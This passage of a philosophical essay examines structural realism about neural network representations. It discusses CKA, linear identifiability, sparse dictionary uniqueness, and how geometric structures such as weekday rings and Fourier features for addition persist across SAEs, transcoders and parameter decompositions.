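The direct evidence is a stronger reason than the induction to doubt today's list of units. Rerunning VPD gives a substantially different set of subcomponents, which would be a reason for caution even if VPD were the first method anyone had tried. Worrall faced a different problem. Two physicists who followed Fresnel's reasoning in the 1820s would have ended up with the same ether, and the disagreement came later, with a new theory. With SAEs and VPD, the same method produces different decompositions that fit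 the same network about equally well, which philosophers call *underdetermination*. Worrall's condition that scientists gave up the old entities is at best partly met, so a structural realist about networks has to rely on underdetermination for much of the case against units. That case is also incomplete, because the latents that do recur carry most of the signal, and nothing in the record so far rules out believing in them.

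## Which relations could a method recover in principle?

A structural realist who no longer believes in individual latents has to say which relations to believe in instead. "The geometry of the activations" is too vague, because geometry includes several kinds of relation, and a change can destroy one kind while preserving another. In 1872 the mathematician Felix Klein proposed distinguishing geometries by the transformations that leave their relations unchanged, and his idea also works for activations.

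### Three kinds of geometry

| Relations | Changes they survive | Example from the ring of weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| Distances and angles | Rotations and reflections | Neighbouring days are equally far apart |
| Linear relations, such as parallelism and shared subspaces | Any invertible linear map, including stretches and shears | All seven days lie in one plane |
| Topology | Any continuous deformation without tearing or merging | The days lie in order around a closed loop |

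Every rotation is an invertible linear map, and every invertible linear map is a continuous deformation. Relations further down the table therefore survive more kinds of change, but we learn less about the activations from them.

Suppose we double every first coordinate, which stretches the ring into an ellipse. The days stay in one plane and in the right order, but they are no longer evenly spaced. Monday is now 1.09 from Tuesday, while Tuesday is 1.70 from Wednesday. Tuesday is even closer to Sunday (1.56) than to Wednesday. "Neighbourhood" is therefore ambiguous. The stretch preserves neighbourhoods in the topologist's sense, which depend only on which points a continuous path passes through on its way to others. It may change a list of each point's nearest neighbours, because that list depends on distances.

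### What centred kernel alignment measures

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common way to compare two representations of the same inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define its linear version as follows. Let *X* be a table of activations with one row per input and one column per coordinate, after subtracting each column's average, and let *Y* be the same kind of table for the second representation. Then

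CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is a form of the kernel alignment used to compare networks: it equals the cosine of the angle between two lists, one for each representation, of the inner products of all pairs of inputs.

Rotating a representation doesn't change its list, and scaling everything by the same factor only multiplies the list by a constant, so neither affects CKA, but stretching in one direction does. CKA therefore measures the first kind of geometry in the table, distances and angles (apart from overall scale). However, the score can stay high even after a large distortion. The ring and the ellipse have a CKA of 0.86, and if we stretch the ring tenfold, until it is almost a line, the score only falls to 0.71. No stretch along one axis can bring it below 0.707 in this example, so a score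 of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the angles were preserved.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the linear maps that bring two representations into the closest agreement, then compares the results. It gives the ring and the ellipse a perfect score because it measures only linear relations.

Kornblith and colleagues give two arguments against measures that ignore invertible linear maps. First, if there are at least as many dimensions as inputs, and the inputs are linearly independent, such a map can move them into any other independent arrangement, so these measures must give every such representation the same score. With the seven days of the week in seven dimensions, a network that arranged them alphabetically would match one that arranged them in calendar order. This problem closely resembles Newman's objection, and it means that a linear match is informative only if the inputs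 comfortably outnumber the dimensions. Second, training itself is sensitive to scale. In simple cases, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, and networks with different random starting points develop similar largest principal components. CCA discards this information.

### What behaviour can fix

Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if unlimited data would single out one setting of it. Networks are not identifiable in this strict sense, since we can swap two neurons, together with their connections, without changing any output. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a weaker result for the last layer. Their theorem covers models that turn an input *x* into a final activation *f*(*x*), hold an output vector *g*(*y*) for each possible answer *y*, and assign probabilities by

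*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y′*))

where the sum runs over all the possible answers *y′*. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form. If two such models give the same probabilities for every input, then, under a condition explained below, an invertible linear map turns the final activations of one into those of the other.

To prove this, we divide the probability of one possible answer, *a*, by the probability of another, *b*. The sums cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is (*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*)) · *f*(*x*). Since the two models agree on all probabilities, they agree on this number too, so each pair of answers gives one linear equation connecting their final activations. With as many independent equations as there are dimensions, we can solve for one activation in terms of the other, and the same linear map works for every input.

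This explains the condition that Roeder and colleagues call *diversity*, which requires enough possible answers, with sufficiently varied output vectors, to supply the independent equations. A model with 768 dimensions needs at least 769 possible answers, and a language model has tens of thousands.

No theorem could give us more than linear relations here, because we can always change the angles without changing the behaviour. Multiply every final activation by an invertible matrix *A* and every output vector by the inverse transpose of *A*. The two changes cancel in each inner product, and every prediction stays the same. (A real transformer rescales its activations just before this step, so *A* has to act after the rescaling.)

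For example, let *A* = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. Its inverse transpose halves the first coordinate. Suppose two inputs have activations (1, 0) and (1, 1), and some word has the output vector (3, 1).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (2, 0) and (2, 1) |
| Output vector | (3, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| Scores for the word | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
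| Angle between the activations | 45° | 26.6° |

The change preserves parallelograms. The points (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1) form one, since the step from the first to the second equals the step from the third to the fourth. After the change, both steps are (2, 0). So if the model represents an analogy such as "king is to man as queen is to woman" by equal steps, its behaviour can determine that relation, but not the size of the angle between "king" and "queen".

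The theorem applies only to models that make identical predictions, so it doesn't establish how similar the activations must be if the predictions are only similar. Roeder and colleagues looked for the effect by running about 2,000 sentences through four published GPT-2 models. The models' final layers were more closely related, as measured by a version of CCA, than any of the three earlier layers examined. This result is consistent with the theorem but doesn't strictly test it, because the four models have different numbers of dimensions and make different predictions. No such theorem exists for earlier layers, so two networks could behave identically even if their middle layers were not linearly related.

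### Do angles matter within one network?

The activations of a trained network are definite vectors, and an angle of 45 degrees between two of them is as much a fact about the network as any of its weights, so a structural realist can believe in it. It is less clear that the angle matters to what the network does, since stretching the activation space and adjusting the weights to compensate would change the angle without changing the network's behavior.

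Only some relations between units pass this test. The fixed connections in an attribution graph are inner products of a vector that one latent writes and a vector that another reads. When we stretch the space, written vectors are multiplied by *A*, like activations, and reading vectors by its inverse transpose, like output vectors, so the connections stay the same. The cosine similarity of two decoder vectors, which researchers usually use to match latents, changes because both vectors are multiplied by *A*.

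There are still reasons to think that angles matter. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations by a measure of their overall size, which a stretch would alter, and Kornblith and colleagues' point about training suggests that networks don't end up with their scales by accident. Steering experiments are weaker evidence that angles matter than they seem. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gradually moved a language model's activations from the average for one weekday to the average for the next, and the probabilities of its answers changed smoothly. They conclude that the shapes formed by such activations influence behaviour. But a suitably stretched network would respond in the same way to the stretched path, so the experiment supports belief in the arrangement of the days without showing that its angles matter.

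Angles matter to SAEs because their training minimises squared distance. After the stretch by diag(2, 1), an error along the first axis counts four times as much as before, so training might produce a different dictionary even though the network's behaviour is the same.

### When are the units unique?

Mathematicians proved results decades ago that a realist about units can use. The *mutual coherence* *m* of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its atoms. According to a theorem that *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) credits to David Donoho and Michael Elad, if some code rebuilds an activation exactly with *k* atoms, and

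*k* < (1 + 1/*m*) / 2,

then no other code with that few atoms rebuilds the same activation. If *m* is 0.1, the right-hand side is 5.5, so codes with up to 5 atoms are unique.

To see why, suppose that *s* atoms of length 1 are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them, with coefficients that are not all zero, adds up to zero. The inner product of this combination with the atom that has the largest coefficient, *c*, is then also zero. That atom contributes *c* to the inner product, and each of the other *s* − 1 atoms contributes at most *mc* in size. The others can cancel *c* only if (*s* − 1)*m* is at least 1, so *s* must be at least 1 + 1/*m*, or 11 in the example. If two different codes with 5 atoms each gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 10 atoms that adds up to zero, which is impossible.

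The theorem takes the dictionary as given, but the realist wants the dictionary itself to be unique. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, proved that it is, up to the order and scale of its atoms, under three main conditions:

- No two different codes with at most *k* atoms give the same activation.
- The atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations. If an atom for Paris never occurred without an atom for France, we couldn't tell where one ended and the other began.
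- There are enough samples of each combination.

The result also holds for noisy data, with small errors in the data leading to proportionally small errors in the atoms. If we moderately overestimate the number of atoms, it still guarantees that we recover part of the dictionary. This is what a realist would hope for, and it shows that the idea of a true list of units is coherent.

Which dictionaries work for the ring of weekdays depends on *k*. If each code may use only one atom, the only seven-atom dictionary that works has one atom pointing at each day. If each code may use two, the dictionary with four atoms at right angles also works, as does every rotation of it. The units are therefore unique only for a given level of sparsity, which the researcher chooses when studying real networks.

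### What real networks may violate

The coherence theorem doesn't cover SAEs of ordinary size. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* gives a lower limit on coherence, the Welch bound, which depends only on the number of atoms and dimensions. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the bound is about 0.033, so the theorem can guarantee uniqueness for at most 15 active atoms per code. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs of this size with 40 active atoms.

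Codes with more atoms may still be unique. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, also give a sharper theorem, based on the smallest number of atoms in the dictionary that are linearly dependent. In a random dictionary with 768 dimensions this number is 769, so codes with up to 384 atoms are unique. Computing it for a trained dictionary is infeasible because it requires searching through combinations of atoms. Trained dictionaries also aren't random. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs often learn pairs of nearly opposite atoms, because ordinary latents can't be negative, and such a pair pushes the coherence close to 1.

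The amount of data is also a problem. Garfinkle and Hillar's general recipe needs more than 10¹⁰¹ samples for a dictionary of this size, whereas Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens. The recipe's sample size is sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may still be possible with far less data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

SAEs also leave a reconstruction error, so other codes can be equally accurate. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen even if every run learns the same dictionary. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative that is just as accurate but sometimes activates different atoms. They therefore measure the stability of the dictionary and of the codes separately. For codes, they divide the number of atoms active in both runs by the number active in at least one. Two codes with 40 active atoms each would score 0.40 if they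 shared about 23.

They compared an ordinary TopK SAE with two modified versions. The first allows negative values. The second does too, and adds a multi-step encoder and a penalty that keeps atoms from overlapping too much when they are active together. The comparison used artificial data generated from 4,096 random atoms and real data from Pythia 160M.

| SAE | Dictionary, artificial data | Codes, artificial data | Dictionary, Pythia | Codes, Pythia |
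|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| All modifications | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial data the fully modified SAE gave almost identical results in every run, so the method can recover the units in practice when they exist and the conditions hold. The ordinary SAE did badly, partly because the artificial codes had negative values. On Pythia the fully modified SAE was less stable than the ordinary one, although it had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues attribute the instability to the difficulty of training. Pythia's activations may also not be sums of separate atoms, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

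Bhalla and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation. Where a concept forms a curved shape, such as a ring, several sets of atoms can represent it equally well, so runs may disagree without any of them being wrong. They prove that an ideal sparse code will still capture the shape if the reconstruction error is low, *k* atoms span the *k*-dimensional subspace that contains the shape, and the coherence is below 1/(2*k* − 1). This limit is the bound from the earlier theorem rearranged, and for a ring in a plane it is 1/3. The theorem guarantees the plane but doesn't determine which two atoms span it. A shared subspace is a linear relation, so in this case theory supports the structural realist over the unit realist.

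*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models. It describes a proposal to fine-tune the model together with its SAE while forcing the atoms towards right angles to one another, which would make the features identifiable. But fine-tuning changes the network, so success would not show that the original network had a unique list of features.

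### Many circuits for one behaviour

Explanations of a whole computation face a similar problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and count those that passed the usual tests. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every circuit in it by deleting all the other neurons and connections, and 85 circuits still gave the right answer every time. They then checked which logic gates the neurons in each of these circuits could be computing and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

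Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, and the other checks whether the first input alone is 1 or the second alone is. For each algorithm, they looked for neurons that could stand for its intermediate steps. They tested each possible assignment of steps to neurons by giving those neurons the values they would have had on a different input and checking that the output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms had assignments that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

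These counts overstate the number of rival algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues also call two explanations incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Still, two different algorithms passed a strict causal test in one network. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to compute several gates at once, but adding gates beyond four did not noticeably reduce it further. Large models do many things at once, which may make them less ambiguous than these small networks. But in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

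Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Without such criteria, the two XOR algorithms have to share only their inputs and outputs, whereas Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories also shared the equations at the surface of the glass. A structural realist about circuits needs rival circuits to share an intermediate relation like those equations, but the usual tests do not require this.

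## Does relational geometry survive when the units change?

Theorems show which relations a method could recover. To learn which ones researchers have recovered in practice, we need findings that they studied with one kind of unit and later with another, preferably in the same network. Four findings come close: curve detectors in an image classifier, the ring of weekdays, addition in language models, and attention patterns. Few of the researchers were testing whether structure survives a change of units, so the record is incomplete for all four.

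### Curve detectors

InceptionV1, the image classifier with the car neuron, also has neurons that respond to curves. In 2020 Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues described these neurons as a family. Each responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, and its response fades as the curve turns. The family had gaps at some orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Liv Gorton trained SAEs on the network's early layers and found latents for additional curves that filled in gaps.

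The feature survived the change from neurons to latents, and so did the family's arrangement by orientation. The only change is that the neurons no longer count as the whole family, because the SAE filled a gap in it. Filling a gap is better evidence than finding the same detectors again, because the SAE had no single neuron to copy.

However, the arrangement by orientation tells us little about the network. Orientation is a property of the pictures, so we can arrange any units that each prefer one orientation in this way, whatever the network does with them. It is more useful to trace relations inside the network, as Cammarata and colleagues also did when they followed the weights that build the curve neurons from simpler line detectors and connect them to detectors for larger shapes. Gorton's result concerns what the latents respond to, so it leaves open whether the same connections exist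 between latents.

### The ring of weekdays

Joshua Engels and colleagues reported the ring in 2024. They grouped SAE latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, looked at what each group reconstructed on its own, and found a group in GPT-2 small that reconstructed the days of the week as a circle. Researchers have found the ring often since, and Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* cites four papers for circular days and months.

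Bhalla and colleagues studied what SAEs do to such a shape in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. They gave the model 420 sentences ending in a day of the week and recorded the layer-19 activations at the last word. These activations formed the ring along their main axes of variation. An SAE can represent a ring in several ways, which are easiest to see on the invented ring of radius 1 with Monday at 0 degrees.

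In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the flat subspace that contains the shape, and the whole group is active at every point. Suppose an SAE has a constant of (−1, −1), one latent that points right and one that points up. For a day at angle θ, the latents take the values 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, which are never negative. Monday is (2, 1) and Thursday is (0.10, 1.43). Neither latent stands for a day, but the two values together give each day's position.

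In *tiling*, many latents each cover part of the shape. Place cells, neurons in the hippocampus, cover space in a similar way, each active when an animal is in one particular area. In the extreme case, which Bhalla and colleagues call *shattering*, the latents have almost no overlap, as in dictionary B with its one atom per day. In *dilution*, several latents are active at each point, the active set changes gradually along the shape, and the total number of latents is much larger than the shape requires. Dictionary A is a small-scale example, with four atoms for a plane and two active at a time.

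To distinguish capture from tiling, Bhalla and colleagues kept only the *n* most useful latents for a shape and measured how much of the shape's variance they could reconstruct. The captured ring scores 1 with two latents. Dictionary B scores 2/7, or 0.29, with two latents because it cannot reconstruct the other five days. It needs all seven latents to reach 1.

They first tried this on artificial data. They made 48 shapes of eight types, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four different shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on these sums, with between 3 and 25 latents active at once. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with many more, the shapes were diluted. Four is surprisingly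 low, since four shapes of these types have about ten dimensions in total on average. On the grouping test described below, the best range was roughly 8 to 16.

None of the five SAE designs trained on Llama, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, captured the shapes compactly. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions. Individual latents covered short stretches of a shape or activated repeatedly along it. Years form a helix, along which some latents tracked the decade and others responded to the last digit, activating once every ten years. For weekdays, latents tended to respond most to single days, but the boundaries between them depended on the SAE's design. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while SAEs with a sparsity penalty divided it along straight lines.

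So the ring survives in these SAEs, but only as a property of a group of latents, and someone has to find the group.

### Finding the group from what fires together

Latents that represent the same shape ought to have related activity, but simple measures of co-activation are misleading. A latent that is nearly always active will accompany everything else. Bhalla and colleagues therefore borrowed the Ising model, which physicists invented to describe magnets. Let *s*ᵢ be +1 if latent *i* is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

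exp( Σ *J*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ )

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often latent *i* is active, and the *coupling* *J*ᵢⱼ for the direct connection between two latents once we know what all the others are doing. With only two latents, the coupling has a simple formula:

*J* = ¼ ln( (both active × neither active) / (only first × only second) )

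The table below gives invented counts for three pairs of latents over 1,000 passages, along with the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation of the on/off values.

| Pair of latents | Both | Only first | Only second | Neither | Phi | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two that capture one shape | 95 | 5 | 5 | 895 | 0.94 | 2.03 |
| Two that cover different days | 1 | 99 | 99 | 801 | −0.10 | −0.63 |
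| A very common one and an unrelated rare one | 90 | 810 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the common latent is active in 90% of the passages that activate the rare one, yet the coupling is correctly zero. The middle row shows why correlation can miss a tiled shape. When two latents are each active only 10% of the time, their correlation can't fall below −0.11 even if they never coincide, so strong mutual exclusion produces only a weak correlation, while the coupling is clearly negative. A group can therefore be marked by strong positive couplings, in the case of capture, or strong negative ones, in the case of shattering. Dilution produces a mixture of signs and is the hardest case to recognise.

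Bhalla and colleagues tested five measures of relatedness on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, which they had chosen using labelled data. Couplings clearly separated the three groups, as did the simpler probability that one latent is active given that another is. Correlation did not, and neither did the cosine similarity of decoder vectors, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the ring. Two latents that capture a plane may be at right angles, and two that cover different parts of a ring may point in different directions. A structural realist who wants to preserve the ring therefore shouldn't expect its latents to be close together.

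When the researchers used the procedure to search a whole SAE without labels, they found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. They also found one they hadn't known about, for degrees of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They don't report a group for days from this search. They describe such after-the-fact recovery as unreliable and a workaround until someone designs methods that look for shapes directly.

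### Do different SAEs agree about a shape?

Bhalla and colleagues also compared SAEs with one another using *optimal transport*, which finds the matching between two collections with the smallest total mismatch. Decoder vectors matched poorly across SAEs. The latents' activity matched only slightly better on random text, but it matched strongly on inputs from a single shape. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that different SAEs preserve the geometry that latents encode together, but not the latents themselves.

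This is the most direct support for structural realism in the four histories, but it is limited. Bhalla and colleagues describe no baseline for chance agreement, and inputs from one curve give two SAEs fewer ways to differ than random text does. Most of the SAEs also share their basic design and rebuild the same activations well, so they could hardly have lost the shape, though whether that makes agreement inevitable is a separate problem.

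For SAEs that differ more fundamentally, Bhalla and colleagues prove a negative result. An ordinary SAE adds up directions, but some SAEs treat concepts as points, or landmarks, and describe each activation as a weighted average of a few of them. Suppose an activation is the sum of a weekday and a month, each from its own ring of radius 1, and the two rings lie in planes at right angles. Every landmark that fits the data must be near such a sum, so it is about 1 or more away from the ring of weekdays. Together, the landmarks cover a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface made of all the combinations. An analyst who used directions could report two rings, while one who used landmarks would report a torus and need further work to separate the rings. The distances between the rebuilt activations would be the same in both reports, but the shapes of the individual concepts would not survive the change.

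### Addition

In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues explained arithmetic in several language models as a "bag of heuristics". They found a sparse set of neurons that each recognise a simple pattern in the numbers, such as one of them falling in a certain range, and promote answers that fit. In the same year Tianyi Zhou and colleagues described addition in terms of *Fourier features*. A Fourier feature with period *T* represents a number *n* by the pair

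cos(2π*n*/*T*), sin(2π*n*/*T*)

which is a position on a circle that repeats every *T* numbers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* uses the number 17 as an example. It sits at 1 on the circle of period 2, at 2 on the circle of period 5, at 7 on the circle of period 10 and at 17 on the circle of period 100. The largest circle alone would distinguish all the numbers below 100, but neighbours on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. On the circle of period 2 they are on opposite sides, which makes 17 easy to distinguish from 16 and 18.

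Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark then analysed GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. According to a summary by the research institute IAIFI, the models represent numbers as helices with several periods and add them using a "Clock" algorithm that combines the helices geometrically. A helix combines movement around a circle with movement along a straight line. Combining the circular parts amounts to adding angles, for example through the identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

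Attribution graphs gave another description, though of a different model. Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found one path that estimated the size of the answer and another that computed its last digit. Ten latents, one for each last digit, could tile a circle of period 10 just as seven latents can tile the week. Their result allows this reading but doesn't establish it, and others can't check it because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights.

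### The ring is not where the model adds

Engels and colleagues argued from interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that models use the rings of days and months to answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" A model could answer this by rotating six steps around the ring from August. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for such a rotation in Llama 3.1 8B but found ordinary addition. The model treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14, and converts 14 to February.

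The model's mistakes already suggest that it doesn't answer by rotating around a ring of months. With January numbered 1, it answers every month question correctly when the sum is 12 or less, but only 55% of those with a larger sum. Rotation wouldn't explain this difference, because on a ring the step from December to January is the same as any other.

To locate the computation, Feucht and colleagues used *distributed alignment search*, which learns a small subspace of the activations that carries one quantity, such as the starting month. They run the model on two prompts and swap only the part of the activation that lies in this subspace:

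**h** = **h**ₒ + *R*(*R*ᵀ**h**꜀ − *R*ᵀ**h**ₒ)

Here **h**ₒ is the activation for the original prompt, **h**꜀ is the activation for the other prompt, and the columns of *R* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. If the original is "six months after October" and the other starts from April, a successful swap makes the model answer "October", which is six months after April. On test prompts, swapping the starting day, month or hour just before the layer 18 MLP succeeded 93 to 99% of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate for months was about 80 percentage points lower, and the answer itself could be swapped. The addition therefore seems to happen in that MLP, at the last position in the prompt.

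Feucht and colleagues then swapped activations between month questions and plain sums. Moving the result of "6 + 8 =" into a month question made the model answer "February". Moving the result of "six months after August" into a sum made it output 14, or sometimes 114. Counting outputs like 114, the model gave the expected number in more than 60% of cases. Month questions with the same answer produced different numbers. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March and share the same point on a ring of 12 months, so the model must have represented the sum itself, not just a position on the ring.

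Feucht and colleagues still found the ring at the position of the day or month in the question, in layer after layer. At the last position, though, they couldn't reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the sum was available. At layer 18 they found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, the same kind that earlier researchers had found for numbers. So Engels and colleagues' ring survived as a description of how the model stores weekdays and months, but not of how this model calculates with them. Engels and colleagues used two other models, so Feucht and colleagues' results on Llama 3.1 8B don't directly contradict theirs.

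The same network contains more than one arrangement of the months, so a claim about which concepts are close together must name the layer, the position in the text and the subspace. July and August are neighbours on the ring of months, but as the numbers 7 and 8 they are as far apart as possible on the circle of period 2. On the circle of period 10, sums of 4 and 14 coincide, although they stand for April and February.

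### What survived in the case of addition

Fourier features survived a real change of method in a model that Kantamneni and Tegmark had also studied. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums and recovered the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then used the probes to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, which the probes had not been trained on. Because they fitted only circles, their experiments don't show whether the straight part of the helix survived.

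Feucht and colleagues also looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors lay largely in the subspace that carries the sum, and found 28, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Setting these 28 to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and setting all the other neurons in the MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%, with most of the losses on sums of two large numbers. The 28 neurons form one cluster for each period, and each cluster writes to the circle with that period. One neuron with a period of 10, for example, responds to both 06:00 and 16:00.

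Such a neuron looks like one of Nikankin's heuristics, and a reader who knew only about the neurons might have called the collection a bag of heuristics. The circles explain why these neurons belong together. In each cluster, the neurons' output vectors, scaled by their activity, add up to a vector that points at the position of the arithmetic sum on that circle. The later account therefore keeps the older units and organises them, which improves understanding but weakens the analogy with Fresnel, whose ether molecules do not reappear in Maxwell's theory.

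The experiments have weak points. To steer the model with the probes, Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times larger. Goodfire's post about the work concludes that the circles are "real computational objects used by the network", but a footnote admits that the magnified circles leave the explanation incomplete. The account also fits weekdays less well than months. Patching between weekdays and sums worked best with Monday counted as 5, but steering worked best with Monday counted as 2 (and Saturday as 0). The researchers chose each numbering because it gave the best results, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They are more confident that the model uses the same neurons for weekdays, because removing those neurons damages performance on weekdays too.

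### Attention patterns

An attention head scores how strongly the current position attends to an earlier one by turning the current activation *x* into a query and the earlier activation *y* into a key, then taking their inner product. Researchers used to assign single heads behaviours such as attending to the previous word or finding an earlier occurrence of a name.

Parameter decomposition divides up this computation differently, because the query matrices of all the heads in a layer form one large matrix, and so do the key matrices. A rank-one subcomponent of either can affect every head. Suppose a query subcomponent reads along *v* and writes *u*, and a key subcomponent reads along *v*′ and writes *u*′. If *u*ₕ and *u*′ₕ are the parts of *u* and *u*′ that belong to head *h*, then, ignoring any adjustments for position and scale, the pair adds

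(*v* · *x*)(*v*′ · *y*)(*u*ₕ · *u*′ₕ)

to that head's score. The first two factors are the same in every head, while the third is a fixed number for each head. If that number is 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0 in four heads, a researcher who tests heads one by one might name the first head after the behaviour, although it supplies only 40% of the combined strength.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that attention subcomponents typically span several heads. Besides the pair that attends to recent words, they studied a query subcomponent that is active on some copula verbs, such as forms of "to be". With one key subcomponent, it detects "it" followed by such a verb, which helps to distinguish sentences that begin with "it is" from those that begin with "there is". It does largely the same job with another key subcomponent. The decomposition therefore suits behaviours shared between heads better than assigning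 one head to each behaviour, but it doesn't assign a single query-key pair to each behaviour either.

The behaviour, the pattern of which words attend to which, clearly survived. But this pattern is part of the network's ordinary computation, and anyone can read it off without choosing a decomposition. It is more like the percentage of light that glass reflects than the equations at the surface. To find a retained relation, we would have to compare how the old heads and the new subcomponents connect to other parts of the same network. Cao and colleagues came closest when they recovered the roles of some heads in GPT-2 small, though they already knew where to look. Earlier parameter-decomposition work also recovered *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it, but in a transformer trained on a toy version of that task.

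### Geometry across a whole dictionary

Shapes that researchers already expected, such as the arrangement of the days of the week, may be unusually easy to retain. Studying all the latents at once avoids selecting for such shapes. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for two kinds of structure among the latents of SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and found one.

Li and colleagues looked for sets of four concepts that form a parallelogram, as "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" would if the step from "man" to "woman" equaled the step from "king" to "queen". They computed the differences between pairs of decoder vectors and grouped similar differences together, but found "mostly noise". They then examined the model's own activations in an early layer, where latents often correspond to single words. There too, each set of four points was usually far from a parallelogram,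 partly because word length was the largest axis of variation.

Li and colleagues found clearer parallelograms and trapezoids after applying *linear discriminant analysis*, which identifies the directions that best separate known groups and drops the rest. The improvement is hard to interpret because the method requires specifying in advance which pairs belong together, and in a high-dimensional space it can tighten known groups to some extent even in noise. Li and colleagues could not find equal steps in the latents. This is awkward for a structural realist because equal steps are a linear relation, the kind that the theorem of Roeder and colleagues shows is preserved in a model's final layer.

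They had more success at a larger scale. In 50,000 documents, they recorded which of about 16,000 latents were active in the same block of 256 tokens. They then grouped latents that tended to occur together, with one group for code and mathematics, for example, and another for ordinary English. They also grouped the latents using only the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. The two groupings agreed more than they did when the labels were shuffled, by 954 standard deviations. In a second test, a classifier predicted a latent's co-occurrence group from its direction better than from random directions, by 74 standard deviations.

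Those numbers clearly show a relation, but they don't measure its strength. With 16,000 latents, even a modest tendency is many standard deviations from chance. The result also seems to conflict with Bhalla and colleagues' finding that decoder similarity doesn't reveal which latents belong together. The two findings probably apply at different scales. Latents for code may point in broadly similar directions even if the latents for Tuesday and Wednesday are not especially close within their own region. If so, there is more reason to believe in coarse neighbourhoods than in fine ones, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether the neighbourhoods persist in transcoders or parameter components.

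In 2024, Michael Lan and colleagues compared the latents of SAEs trained on different language models. They paired latents whose activity on the same text was most strongly correlated, then used a version of CCA to compare how the decoder vectors were arranged in the two SAEs. The arrangements were more similar for these pairs than for random pairs, which are a sensible baseline. Latents with similar activity therefore tend to have similarly arranged decoder vectors, up to a linear map. However, this experiment changed the network while keeping the interpretability method the same.

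### Convergence between networks

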